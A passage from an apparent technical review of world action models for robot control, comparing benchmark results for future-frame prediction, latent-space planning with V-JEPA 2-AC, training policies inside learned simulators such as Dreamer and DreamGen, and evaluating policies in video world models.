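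The gap between Fast-WAM and the joint version varies widely by task. On RoboTwin's clean scenes, Fast-WAM opened the microwave 62% of the time and the joint version 3%. Fast-WAM's average lead comes entirely from three of the 50 tasks (opening the microwave, pressing a stapler and putting a can in a basket). Without them, the joint version would be ahead by just over a percentage point. A more serious limitation is that both benchmarks test conditions close to the training data. RoboTwin's training set included 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes.

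### Where the current frame is not enough

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison in September 2026 with tests that differ from the training data. They kept Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings and changed only the attention mask, which determines whether the action tokens can use the future frames. Every model had the same training budget. To test on unseen tasks, they withheld each of LIBERO's four suites in turn and trained on the other three. In some of these runs, they also trained the model's video part, but not the rest of the model, on action-free video of the withheld tasks. On RoboTwin, they withheld ten randomly chosen tasks.

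| Test (success in percent) | Generates the future | Current frame only |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered scenes | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| LIBERO, 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| LIBERO, 5 demonstrations per task | 91.5 | 78.2 |
| RoboTwin, 10 demonstrations per task | 35.0 | 4.8 |
| LIBERO, unseen tasks, no video of them | 6.25 | 2.10 |
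| LIBERO, unseen tasks, action-free video | 69.90 | 5.90 |
| RoboTwin, unseen tasks, action-free video | 47.3 | 4.8 |

The first row reproduces Fast-WAM's result, but nearly all the others contradict the broader interpretation of it. The gap on altered scenes is well supported. Tang and colleagues measured it at about 16 points in the matched test described in the previous section, and a third group found 17.

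The largest gap is for tasks learned from action-free video, probably because of how the two models are connected. Suppose a model is trained on clips of a mug going into a drawer, with no commands attached. Its video part learns to predict the mug's path. If the action expert can read that prediction, it only has to turn the predicted movement into commands, which it has learned to do from other tasks. In Fast-WAM the mask blocks this route, so training on the clips can affect the commands only by changing the features of the current frame, and those turned out to change very little.

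Without video of the new task, both designs mostly failed. The same happened on LIBERO-OOD, where Cosmos Policy, which predicts a future, did about as badly as Fast-WAM. Generating a future doesn't by itself enable a robot to do a new task.

### One pass over pure noise

Zhou and colleagues then tested how much of the future the action expert needs. Without retraining the model that generates the future, they ran its video transformer for only the first few of ten denoising steps, then held its features fixed while the action expert continued.

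Almost all the benefit came from the first step. On LIBERO-Spatial, the only suite used for this test, a single step beat the current-frame model by 26.4 points on altered scenes, 8.2 points with ten demonstrations per task, and 89.8 points on unseen tasks with action-free video. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points in any setting and slightly reduced performance on altered scenes.

The future frames help even at the first step, when they are still pure noise, because the transformer must predict a velocity. As in the example of the two grips, the best velocity points at the average of the futures that fit the current image and the instruction. To predict it, the network's inner layers need some forecast of where the mug and the gripper will go, and the action expert reads those layers.

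The noise itself matters too. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with zeros or learned placeholder values, success on unseen tasks with video fell from 97.2% to about 10%. They attribute the drop to the backbone's pretraining, which trained it to turn noisy video into clean video and did not include the substitutes.

Their own model, Simple-WAM, always stops after that first run. Its cost is

C_vid + K·C_act

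and it takes 74.7 milliseconds per chunk. Comparing the three measured times shows where the time goes. Nine extra runs of the video transformer account for the difference between 286.9 and 74.7 milliseconds, or about 24 each. Including the future tokens in one run costs only 13 milliseconds more than leaving them out. In training, Simple-WAM sets the future frames to pure noise half of the time and otherwise uses the normal range of noise levels. Always using pure noise did worse than the mixture, and so did the normal range alone.

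Simple-WAM succeeded on 79.5% of LIBERO-Plus, 12 points above the model that finishes generating its video. It also did better on LIBERO's unseen tasks with action-free video (73.6%). Given ten demonstrations per task, the two models performed about equally, with Simple-WAM at 97.2%. Simple-WAM trailed slightly on RoboTwin's unseen tasks with video, at 44.5% against 47.3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar lighting or camera angles corrupt a generated future but not pure noise.

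They also tested the three designs on four tasks with a real two-armed robot, using 200 demonstrations and 30 runs per task. The scores below measure task progress, not success rates.

| Real-robot test (task progress in percent) | Generates the future | Current frame only | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 87.0 | 87.6 | 85.3 |
| Changed lighting, layout or background | 68.3 | 25.2 | 69.2 |
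| 50 demonstrations per task | 66.7 | 37.2 | 69.6 |
| Unseen task, action-free video of it | 68.9 | 10.0 | 87.8 |

The unseen task was to store objects in a stated order. The four training tasks already included storing blocks and moving things in order, so this tested a new combination of skills more than a new movement. Without the video, none of the three models got above 4%.

These results may differ from DreamZero's, which lost 31 points when it dropped to one denoising step, because DreamZero cut the steps for its actions as well as its video. Simple-WAM runs the video transformer once but still denoises the actions in ten steps, so it can converge on one of several good grips. It also draws separate noise levels for video and actions during training, so the action expert learns from noisy frames from the start. DreamZero-Flash adds similar training at the end.

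Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built AoE, reached much the same design in *Faster-WAM* a month before Simple-WAM. Their model also runs the video transformer once over noisy future frames and stores the features. To save time, the action expert reads those features at only eight of its 30 layers, each time taking a weighted mix of the video layers since the last reading.

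On LIBERO-Plus, Faster-WAM succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for a model that generates the whole future and 49.1% for Fast-WAM. The difference between the last two is the 17-point gap mentioned above. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of Faster-WAM without the future tokens but otherwise unchanged. It scored 51.0%, so the future tokens account for almost all of the gain over Fast-WAM. Faster-WAM was also quicker than Fast-WAM on the same GPU, at 253 milliseconds against 321, because the lighter action side saved more time than the extra video tokens added.

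When picking strawberries with a real robot, Fast-WAM succeeded 96.7% of the time under normal conditions but only 45.6% of the time with new backgrounds, altered lighting or unfamiliar objects nearby. Under those changes, Faster-WAM succeeded 71.1% of the time, and the model that generates the future succeeded 55.6% of the time.

### Putting the forecast into the current frame

Two other results show that a policy can be robust without using future tokens while it acts, contrary to what the earlier results suggest.

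The first comes from another model called *Faster-WAM*, by Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), a team led from Huawei. They argue that the large action experts in most WAMs overfit the limited robot demonstrations, and they cut theirs from 30 layers to one. That layer reads a learned mixture of all 30 layers of the video transformer and receives the instruction and the robot's state only through the video features. The model uses no future tokens when it acts.

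It still succeeded on 78.3% of LIBERO-Plus, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM, which has the same backbone. When the camera angle changed, it scored 76.5% and Fast-WAM scored 16.4%. It takes 52 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 196 for Fast-WAM on the same GPU, and nearly all of the saving comes from its smaller action expert. On four real tasks with a Franka arm, the two scored about the same, 81.3% for it and 80.0% for Fast-WAM. Ma and colleagues did not test it with fewer demonstrations or with action-free video of unseen tasks, the conditions under which Fast-WAM did worst.

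The second result comes from DREAMFREE, a method designed to move the forecast into the features of the current frame. *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (Jo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes two training stages. In the first, a frozen copy of the video model processes a clip that includes the real future frames. A second copy, the encoder, processes only the current frame and the instruction, and learns to reproduce the frozen model's internal features, a technique called distillation. This stage needs no action labels, and the encoder also continues training on ordinary video generation. In the second stage, a separate action module learns from demonstrations to turn the encoder's features into commands.

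Jo and colleagues tested whether the distilled encoder's features contained the video model's forecast. They trained small networks to recover the robot's actions from different sets of features. The distilled encoder's features gave lower errors than the original video model's features for the same single frame. These errors were nearly as low as those from the original model with the real future frames as input.

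The gain carried over to control. On RoboCasa-Kitchen, a simulated benchmark of 24 kitchen tasks with 50 demonstrations each, DREAMFREE succeeded 71.7% of the time with a 14-billion-parameter backbone and 58.5% with a 5-billion one. Fast-WAM scored about 44% with either, so it gained almost nothing from the larger backbone. When DREAMFREE was trained without distillation, its success rate fell to 47.2%. Training the larger model on extra action-free video of robots in simulated kitchens raised its success rate to 74.4%.

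Distillation also let the policy learn from video without action labels. On composite kitchen tasks for which the robot had no action labels, success rose from zero to 21.7% after the encoder trained on videos of those tasks. Without distillation, training on the same videos left success at zero. When the videos showed a different robot, average success on another set of tasks rose from 6.7% to 30%. The policy still did not learn some tasks from video, such as putting something inside a cabinet when it could not already open one.

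Jo and colleagues tested each model on real Franka arms, with five runs of each of ten tasks similar to those in DROID. DREAMFREE succeeded in 64% of runs, DreamZero in 56% and π0.5 in 16%. DREAMFREE's lead over DreamZero is only four runs out of 50, so it could easily be chance, but DREAMFREE is clearly faster. On H200 GPUs, it makes 11 decisions per second and is 17.8 times as fast as the public DreamZero model. That implies DreamZero takes about 1.6 seconds per chunk on this hardware, much longer than the 150 milliseconds it reaches on newer chips with one-step denoising.

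Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *W2A*, removing the video model entirely when the robot acts. During training, a small action network learns to match a compressed version of the video model's features, and it then runs alone. It scored 95.9% on LIBERO and ran about 21 times faster than a representative WAM. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that tests chains of five instructions in an unseen environment, it completed an average of 4.30 instructions, close to the 4.33 of an earlier policy that keeps its video model.

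### What would reconcile the results

*WAMotor* (2026), a late-November paper on speeding up these models, still lists both the view that predicted futures are optional after training and the view that removing them harms robustness. The measurements conflict less than these summaries do. Every group that tested Fast-WAM's parity result in familiar conditions reproduced it, in simulation and on real robots. The large gaps appear when the scene changes, demonstrations are few or the task is new, and Yuan and colleagues' simulated benchmarks included none of these conditions.

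Huawei's model is harder to explain, because it handles altered scenes without using predictions of the future. One possible explanation is that Fast-WAM has two separate weaknesses. Its deep action expert may depend too much on details of the demonstrations, and its current-frame features may contain little about what happens next. A smaller action expert would help with the first problem, and future tokens or distillation would help with the second. Results on LIBERO-Plus could not distinguish the two problems, because the benchmark changes the scene and the wording but keeps the tasks. A test on unseen tasks, with action-free video of them for training, could distinguish them, because a smaller expert gets no new information unless the video training changes the current-frame features.

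The work covered here does not include the experiment needed to settle this question. That experiment would compare Huawei's action expert, with and without noisy future tokens, against Simple-WAM and a distilled encoder like DREAMFREE's, using the same backbone and data for all of them and evaluating them on Zhou and colleagues' tests. It would also need a larger backbone, because Zhou and colleagues caution that their conclusions rest on a 5-billion-parameter model without robot pretraining, and DREAMFREE's gains from a larger backbone suggest that size could change the ranking.

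The claim that one pass over noise is enough also needs a harder test than LIBERO-Spatial. A prediction that averages over possible futures may be good enough when the instruction leaves one sensible way to proceed. When there are several, a fully generated video, which shows only one of them, might be worth the extra computation.

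## Using a world model as a simulator for planning, training and testing

The models described so far turn an instruction into the robot's next movements. A world model can also predict the result of a movement the robot might make. This forward dynamics model, p(o′ | o, a), can stand in for a simulator. A planner can use it to compare movements before the robot makes any, a policy can practise in it, and engineers can test a policy in it without tying up a real robot. Failed attempts would teach an imitation policy to copy the failure, but they are useful training data for a forward dynamics model, because a gripper that misses a mug shows the result of its movement just as well as one that grasps it.

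### Giving a video generator the robot's actions

A video generator such as Wan takes a picture and one caption for the whole clip. A simulator must take a separate action for each moment and produce each frame before the next action arrives. *Vid2World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) converts an existing generator, DynamiCrafter, to do both.

Huang and colleagues first stopped later frames from influencing earlier ones. A mask does this in attention layers. DynamiCrafter also has convolution layers, which compute each frame's features as a weighted sum over neighbouring frames, including the next one. Deleting the next frame's weight would discard part of what the layer had learned, so they instead assume that features change in a roughly straight line over a few frames. The next value is then about twice the present one minus the previous one.

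Suppose the weights for the previous, present and next frames are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Moving the next frame's weight onto the other two gives the present frame a weight of 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1 and the previous frame a weight of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. For a feature with values 3, 4 and 5, the original sum is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. The new sum is also 1.1 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.1, without using the next frame's value of 5.

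Training had to change too. In step-by-step generation the past frames are clean and only the newest is noisy, but that combination never occurs in training if all frames of a clip share one noise level. Huang and colleagues therefore draw a separate noise level for each frame. A small network turns each action into a vector and adds it to the features of the frame that follows the action. Training leaves out some actions at random, so that generation can apply to actions the same guidance that DreamZero applies to instructions:

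ε̂ = (1 + λ) · ε(with the action) − λ · ε(without it)

Here ε is the network's estimate of the noise in the new frame, and λ sets the strength. If the estimate is 0.5 with the action and 0.3 without it, then λ = 1 gives 0.7, which doubles the effect of the action. Huang and colleagues prove that this amounts to favouring frames from which an inverse dynamics model could recover the action. If λ is too high, the frames become over-sharpened and quality drops.

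Vid2World reports the Fréchet video distance on recordings from Google's RT-1 robots, which is lower when generated clips resemble real ones as a group. The distance was 237.6 for the original generator, 24.2 for the best earlier way of adding actions to it, and 18.5 for Vid2World. In shorter runs that tested each part, exaggerating the actions cut the distance from 28.6 to 22.4, while converting the convolution weights made much less difference. The full training run took about seven days on four A100 GPUs.

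The form of the action input also matters. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of world models for testing robot policies, compared several forms on the same 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan. It scored how closely the generated arm followed the recorded path, with higher scores being better. A model with no action input scored 0.158, and one that received actions through attention, as it receives text, scored only 0.162. Drawing the planned gripper pose as a picture and stacking it on the noisy latent raised the score to 0.353. The drawing gives each part of the image direct information about what should move there.

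In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept the actions as numbers but changed how the model receives them. They started with NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5, pretrained it further on video of people, and then trained it on recordings from the target robot. Because the model's autoencoder compresses every four frames into one latent frame, they gave each latent frame only the four actions that correspond to it, expressed relative to the robot's pose at the start of that frame. They tested this on movements absent from the robot's training data, such as patting a toy or reaching for an object and missing. Relative actions alone barely changed pixel accuracy (from 19.45 to 19.48 decibels), but also grouping the actions in fours raised it to 20.78.

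Failed and aimless movements matter in a forward model's training data for the same reason they matter for inverse models, which learn the experts' habits when trained only on expert demonstrations. A forward model that predicts that every gripper near a mug will end up holding it would not be able to distinguish a good grasp from a bad one.

### Planning by comparing predictions

The standard way to choose actions with a forward dynamics model is model predictive control:

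1. Take a camera image of the present and an image of the goal, and encode both.
2. Draw many candidate action sequences at random.
3. Predict the outcome of each candidate with the world model.
4. Score each candidate by the distance between its predicted outcome and the goal.
5. Draw new candidates around the best ones, and repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. Execute only the first action of the winning sequence, take a new image and start again.

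Step 5 is called the cross-entropy method. Suppose the gripper has to move 10 centimetres to the right, and the first five candidates are −6, 2, 5, 9 and 14. The predicted distances from the goal are then 16, 8, 5, 1 and 4. The best two candidates are 9 and 14, so the next round draws new candidates around their average, 11.5, with a narrower spread, and later rounds close in on 10. The robot needs no demonstration of the task because the goal image defines it.

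V-JEPA 2, from Meta, applies this method in a latent space instead of pixels. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, its encoder trained on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of hidden parts of each clip rather than their pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a second stage, which freezes the encoder and trains a 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of DROID. The predictor takes the features of the frames so far, the gripper's state and the action, and outputs the features of the next frame. Its loss is the absolute difference between predicted and true features, both one step ahead and two steps ahead, with the second prediction made from the first.

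The paper calls the 62 hours "unlabeled" because they have no task names, rewards or success labels. However, every frame includes the gripper's recorded position, rotation and opening, and the change between two frames serves as the action. For judging data efficiency, the 62 hours therefore count as action-labelled data, though the amount is small and includes failed attempts.

For planning, let z be the features of the current image, s the gripper's state and z_goal the features of the goal image. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

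E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where P is the predictor and the bars sum the absolute differences over all features. The researchers tested the method on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. The rival was Octo, a policy pretrained on over a million robot recordings from Open X-Embodiment and then fine-tuned on all of DROID. Both received goal images. The table gives average success over the two laboratories, with ten runs of each task in each.

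| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The gap is large for a model that used so little robot data, though Octo dates from 2024 and is weaker than VLAs such as π0.5. The pick-and-place scores are higher than those for grasping alone, even though pick-and-place includes a grasp, so the ten-run figures are probably rough. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied three goal images showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place, so the planner didn't have to work out the order of the steps.

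Planning with predicted features is much faster than planning with generated video. The researchers also planned with an action-conditioned version of Cosmos, a diffusion video generator, on the same RTX 4090 GPU. For each action, V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 8,000 candidates in 16 seconds, or about 2 milliseconds each, while Cosmos evaluated 800 in four minutes, or about 300 milliseconds each. At 18 actions per pick-and-place attempt, planning would take roughly five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Cosmos reached target positions 80% of the time but never completed a pick-and-place. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC completed 80% of pick-and-place runs with the cup and 50% with the box.

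Even 16 seconds per action is too slow for most work. The method also depends on camera position, because the predictor has to infer which direction in the image is "forward" for the arm from a view that may not include the robot's base. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. The predictor's distance estimates are also rough. In one reaching test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres to one side, but the movement predicted to be best was about 5 centimetres in the same direction. Replanning after each action compensates for such errors.

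### How far ahead a planner can look

V-JEPA 2-AC needed intermediate images for pick-and-place, and Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) examined why in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*. They trained the same small predictor on five frozen encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1, and tested the resulting models on 16 tasks in Meta-World, a simulator for a single robot arm. Expert demonstrations of these tasks take 16 to 53 control steps.

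In the first test, the planner's score ranks the next five steps of an expert demonstration among 100 random alternatives. For a candidate a, and a target taken from the demonstration L steps ahead, the score is

J(a) = min over k ≤ 5 of [1 − cos(ẑₖ(a), z_L)]

where ẑₖ(a) is the predicted state after k steps, z_L is the encoded target, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A low score means that the predicted path passes close to the target. A planner is useful only if the expert's actions get one of the lowest scores. Alrasheed and colleagues required the expert to beat at least 90% of the alternatives, and with five-step predictions this held only for targets five to ten steps away, depending on the encoder.

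A predictor 81 times larger predicted better but did not extend the planner's range. Training on longer sequences of predictions helped only up to five steps. Replacing the learned model with Meta-World's own simulator, which predicts perfectly, showed that prediction errors caused almost none of the failures when targets were 20 steps ahead. At that distance, the planner succeeded 41% of the time with the simulator and 40% with the learned model. With targets five steps ahead, the rates were 92% and 76%.

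The problem comes from scoring candidates by their distance from the target. To take a mug by a handle on its far side, the gripper has to go around the mug, and for the first few steps it may move away from its final position. A five-step prediction ends before the detour brings the gripper closer, so the planner favors pushing straight ahead. When the target is far away, good and poor candidates also end at about the same distance from it, which makes them hard to tell apart.

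Looking further ahead or breaking the task into nearer targets therefore helps more than frequent camera images do. The table shows success across the 16 tasks with V-JEPA 2.1.

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Predicts 5 steps, no new images after the first | 23% |
| Predicts 5 steps, new image after every step | 30% |
| Predicts 30 steps, no new images after the first | 36% |
| Predicts 30 steps, new images, same computation as the 5-step planner | 47% |
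| Predicts 30 steps, new images, six times the computation | 52% |
| Predicts 5 steps, new images, targets 5 steps ahead | 76% |

The targets in the last row came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot facing a new task would not have. Alrasheed and colleagues call finding such targets without an expert an open problem. An instruction-conditioned video generator could in principle generate target frames, as UniPi's does, but they would have to be accurate enough for the robot to follow.

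All the closed-loop tests were in simulation. Results on recorded data from a real WidowX arm were similar, with reliable rankings for targets up to five dataset steps ahead. On the same recordings, the released V-JEPA 2-AC favoured the true actions one step ahead but was close to chance ten steps ahead.

### Letting a policy propose the actions

A planner that draws candidate movements at random wastes most of its predictions on ones unrelated to the task. A VLA proposes sensible movements but doesn't check their likely results. Alrasheed and colleagues combined the two. At each step, a fine-tuned π0, an earlier version of π0.5, proposed eight action sequences. The world model predicted the result of each, and the simulated robot carried out the first step of the sequence whose predicted result was closest to a nearby target.

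This raised success on the 16 tasks from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. Replacing the learned predictor with an untrained one made the combination worse than π0 alone, so the gain came from the learned dynamics and not just from the targets. On seven tasks with room for improvement, the learned model achieved 82% of the gain from a perfect simulator choosing among the same proposals. Success peaked at 16 proposals.

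On unfamiliar variants of objects that π0 had trained on, success rose from 25% to 49%. On tasks with new objects or new motions, it stayed near zero with or without the world model. Selection cannot help there because the world model can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. If each proposal has an independent 30% chance of being good, at least one of eight is good 94% of the time. If the chance is 1%, that falls to 8%, and the robot needs a good proposal at almost every step.

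The targets again came from expert runs, so the 12-point gain is better read as an estimate of what selection can achieve under good conditions than of what a deployed robot would get. Selection also adds a prediction for every proposal at every step, but eight predictions take little computation next to the 8,000 in V-JEPA 2-AC's search.

### Reading a policy out of a frozen model

RoboActualizer drops the search. *One from Infinity* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built UniPi) starts from the premise that a video encoder's features already reflect many ways a scene might continue, so the policy only has to learn which continuation the instruction calls for and which actions produce it. The model receives no actions, so strictly speaking it is not a simulator. RoboActualizer belongs here because it uses the same kind of frozen latent model as V-JEPA 2-AC and replaces thousands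 of predictions per action with one small network.

The encoder is V-JEPA 2.1, which has 300 million parameters and is kept frozen. Two small transformers, with 60 million parameters in total, read its features for the last few camera frames. One learns to predict the features of future frames, and the other learns to predict actions. Like Fast-WAM, the policy discards the predicted future at run time. Because the encoder is frozen, the researchers computed its outputs once, stored them and trained the transformers on one GPU in 15 hours. The policy takes 39 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 112 for Fast-WAM on the same hardware.

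It scored 98.0% on LIBERO, about the same as Fast-WAM. On RoboTwin 2.0, with 50 demonstrations per task, it succeeded 58.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for Fast-WAM and 31.4% for π0.5. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, with about 170 demonstrations per task, it beat π0.5 on all three tasks by 20 to 60 points. On LIBERO-Plus it scored 62.2%, compared with 50.0% for Fast-WAM. That was lower than some VLAs with robot pretraining and the best video-based models in the previous section, which reached 78% to 80%.

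Most of the gain came from predicting future features during training. Without that objective, success on altered scenes fell from 60.0% to 17.9%, so a frozen encoder with a plain action module was a poor policy. Temporal information in the encoder's features also mattered. When V-JEPA 2.1 encoded each frame separately instead of as a clip, success fell to about 45%, and DINOv3's image features gave at most 39.7%. Using the 300-million-parameter encoder instead of an 80-million-parameter one added nine percentage points, while making the small transformers four times larger added one.

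V-JEPA 2-AC can attempt a task that nobody has demonstrated if someone supplies goal images. RoboActualizer follows written instructions and runs several hundred times faster, but it needs demonstrations of each task.

### Training a policy inside the model

A policy can also practise inside a world model, as the Dreamer agents have done since 2020. Dreamer's world model compresses each camera image into a compact state and learns to predict the next state and the reward. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. The robot acts and stores its experience, the world model trains on that experience, and the actor and critic train on short sequences that the world model predicts. The robot then acts again with the improved actor.

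The actor learns to maximise the predicted rewards over a short horizon of H steps, plus the critic's estimate of everything after it:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H·v(s_(H+1))

Here r is a predicted reward, v is the critic, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In practice Dreamer averages such estimates over several horizons. The last term addresses the problem that made the short-sighted planners above fail. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when the mug is on the shelf, 40 steps from now. Every reward in a 15-step prediction is then zero. But the critic measures progress towards success, not just distance from a goal image, so it gives a higher value to a prediction that ends with the mug firmly in the gripper than to one that ends with the mug on the floor.

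Dreamer needs little real experience because most of its practice takes place in the model. On 20 simulated control tasks with camera input, it did better after 5 million steps than a strong method without a world model did after 100 million. DayDreamer applied the same algorithm to physical robots in 2022. A four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator or demonstrations. When researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or quickly get back up. Two robot arms learned to pick up and place objects from camera images and sparse rewards.

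DreamGen, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2025, uses a pretrained video generator to make training data. The researchers fine-tuned the generator on recordings of the target robot, then gave it a starting image and an instruction and had it produce videos of the robot doing tasks that nobody had demonstrated. They labelled each video with actions, using either an inverse dynamics model or a model that infers latent actions, and trained an ordinary policy on the labelled videos. A humanoid robot performed 22 new behaviours this way, although its teleoperated data covered only one pick-and-place task in one environment.

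DreamGen's generator takes instructions rather than actions as input, so it cannot simulate the results of the policy's own mistakes. The method also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that inverse models, including DreamGen's, almost never recovered working actions from unadapted video generators on altered scenes. One difference is that a robot that directly executes a recovered movement fails if the movement is a centimetre off, while a policy trained on thousands of such movements can average out some of the errors and still gets a new camera image after every chunk of actions.

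More recent work lets the policy act inside the video model. Ctrl-World (2025), from Stanford and Tsinghua, trained an action-conditioned model on DROID, ran an existing policy in it and fine-tuned the policy on the successful runs. The policy's success rate on real robots rose by 44.7 percentage points. WMPO (2025) uses reinforcement learning. The policy makes several attempts from the same starting image, a separate network scores each predicted video as a success (1) or a failure (0), and training makes the actions from better-than-average attempts more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is weighted +0.75 and each failure −0.25.

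Reinforcement learning of this kind takes many attempts, so the speed of the model matters. DreamDojo's full version needs 35 denoising steps and produces 2.7 frames per second. Gao and colleagues trained a faster but somewhat less accurate copy that needs four steps, produces 10.8 frames per second on one H100 GPU and can run for more than a minute. At that speed, a thousand one-minute attempts at 10 frames per second take about 15 GPU-hours. A real robot would need at least as long, plus the time to reset the scene after each attempt.

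A policy trained in a learned model, unlike one trained on a real robot, can learn to exploit the model's errors. Suppose a careful grasp works 80% of the time both in reality and in the model, while a sloppy grasp works 30% of the time in reality but 90% in the model. Training in the model will then steer the policy toward the sloppy grasp, and more training will reinforce the error. Planners run the same risk when they pick the best of thousands of predictions. *V-JEPA 2* limits each action to about 13 centimetres partly for this reason, since longer movements were rare in its training data. Tests against real robots can measure how often models make this kind of error.

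### Testing a policy inside the model

Testing a policy on a real robot is slow. Ma and colleagues, the GigaWorld-1 team, note that OpenVLA's evaluation took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 runs, or 2.4 minutes per run, and that nobody can reset a real scene exactly. In a world model, the test starts from the first frame of a real recording. The policy outputs an action, the model predicts the next camera views, and the policy acts on those, until the task should be finished. A person or another model then labels the predicted video as a success or failure.

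Testing in a world model can help compare policies or decide whether one is ready to deploy. The usual measure of agreement with reality is the correlation between success rates in the model and on the robot over a set of policies. A high correlation is enough for comparing versions of a policy, but not for deciding whether one is ready, because the model can still overestimate success rates. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time on the robot and 60%, 75% and 90% of the time in the model. The correlation is 1 and the model ranks the policies correctly, but someone relying on its 60% estimate for the worst policy might deploy one that succeeds only 20% of the time.

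Huang and colleagues used Vid2World to evaluate RT-1 on closing drawers. They tested the policy at the start of its training, 15% of the way through and at the end, and human judges scored the predicted videos. The scores reflected the real differences between the three versions. However, an untrained policy is easy to tell from a fully trained one, and testing three versions of one policy on one task provides little evidence about whether the method can distinguish policies of similar quality.

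GigaWorld-1 is a much larger study. Its benchmark, WMBench, contains 2,989 real recordings of eight tasks, about half of them teleoperated and half from a policy that sometimes failed. Ma and colleagues also collected 324,000 generated video segments from entries to a public competition with more than 100 teams. Each complete run consists of 20 to 30 segments chained together, which gives between 11,000 and 16,000 runs. Three people graded each run from 0 to 3. A run with the same outcome as the real robot got 2 or 3, depending on how realistic it looked, and one with the wrong outcome got 0 or 1.

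The researchers then asked which automatic measures of video quality predict those grades. Each figure is a correlation across the competition entries.

| Automatic measure | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their identity from frame to frame | 0.88 |
| Depth, lighting and overlap look right in 3D | 0.86 |
| The video follows the instruction | 0.84 |
| Text descriptions of the real and generated videos match | 0.11 |
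| Contact between robot and object looks physical | −0.11 |
| Surface texture stays stable | −0.42 |
| The background stays stable | −0.45 |

A model can score well on the last two measures by ignoring the robot's actions and generating a still picture, because nothing in it drifts. A vision-language model measures contact, and Ma and colleagues conclude that such models cannot yet judge physical realism reliably. None of these figures is a correlation between success rates in the model and on the robot, although the grades they predict depend mostly on whether the outcome matched.

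Ma and colleagues' main claim is that their own model, also called GigaWorld-1, improves on strong rivals by 14.9% on the "core evaluator-alignment metric". This metric averages six automatic measures. GigaWorld-1 scores 0.683 on it, and Wan2.2-5B, trained further on the same data, scores 0.595. One of the six measures, the match between text descriptions, barely correlates with the human grades. The 14.9% is therefore evidence that GigaWorld-1 makes better video for evaluating policies, but it doesn't mean that the model's judgments of policies are 14.9% more accurate.

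A more direct test compared simulated and real success rates on four tasks: putting a banana in a basket, putting a bowl on a plate, folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a box. The competition models often overestimated how well the policy would do, because their videos looked plausible even when the policy's actions were poor. GigaWorld-1's success rates were clearly closer to the real ones across the steps of each task. However, the test covered only four tasks, all using the kind of robot on which the model was trained.

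Long simulated runs drift because, unlike in DreamZero, real camera frames never replace the predicted ones. In 40-second runs, several generators that began well lost track of the camera angle or turned one object into another. Ma and colleagues reduced this drift by giving the model a permanent copy of the first frame and a store of older frames at several time scales. For the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan, this raised pixel accuracy between 32 and 40 seconds into a run from 13.4 to 17.4 decibels.

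Judging thousands of videos by hand would use up much of the time saved, so Ma and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to grade them. Its grades exactly matched human grades on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. Its weighted kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.73, a good result but less impressive than the raw match rate. The researchers still recommend that people check the uncertain cases.

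Some policies need changes before they can be tested in a video model. Many take the robot's joint readings as input, which a model that outputs only pictures cannot supply. For their evaluation task, packing fruit with an AgiBot robot, Gao and colleagues trained a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 policy that uses a single camera view and no joint readings. This probably makes the test easier to run, but the tested policy is not quite the one a laboratory would deploy.

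The most persistent error is that world models predict successful contact when the real robot would miss. Ma and colleagues list this problem as unsolved, even for GigaWorld-1. When the real gripper closes a few millimetres beside the mug, the gripper in the generated video may still lift it.

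## Learning a task from few robot demonstrations

Planning and simulated practice reduce the amount of robot data needed, but most groups still teach a robot a new task by demonstrating it. The robot needs more or fewer demonstrations depending on what it has to learn from them.

A demonstration of picking up a mug shows a robot both where the mug should go and which commands move it there. Fifty ten-second recordings at 20 commands per second contain 10,000 commands, each with the images before and after it, but only 50 choices of whether to grasp the handle or the rim. Neighbouring images are almost identical, so these 10,000 examples are less informative than independent ones would be. They still give the robot far more data for linking commands to movement than for choosing how to do the task. If a video generator already predicts a sensible grasp, the demonstrations only need to teach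 inverse dynamics, meaning which commands produce the predicted movement.

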